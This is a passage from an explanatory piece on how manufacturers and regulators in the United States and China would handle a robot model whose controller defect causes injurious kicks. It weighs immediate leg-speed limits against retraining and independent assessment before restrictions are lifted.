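In the United States, the manufacturer would have to report to the consumer agency because 1,000 of the robots are in households. It would probably correct the warehouse robots at the same time, since they use the same controller and it doesn't want further lawsuits. If all 5,000 had gone to warehouses, whether they were corrected would depend largely on the manufacturer. OSHA would probably learn of the injury if the worker was admitted to hospital, because employers must report that within 24 hours, but it would deal with one warehouse at a time.

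In China, the manufacturer would have to warn users and correct the defect in robots used at work and at home. The register could help identify owners. If the manufacturer delayed, it would owe more to people injured in the meantime.

In all three places, the manufacturer would have to choose between acting quickly and waiting for evidence. It could limit leg speed the same day, which would weaken the kick but make falls more likely. Retraining might remove the kick without making falls more likely, but it could introduce a new fault. If an outside assessment took another 60 days, the fleet would kick another 24 times and injure about two more people, unless limiting leg speed or withdrawing the robots protected people in the meantime. A sensible rule would therefore let the manufacturer restrict the robots at once and require independent evidence before it lifts the restriction.
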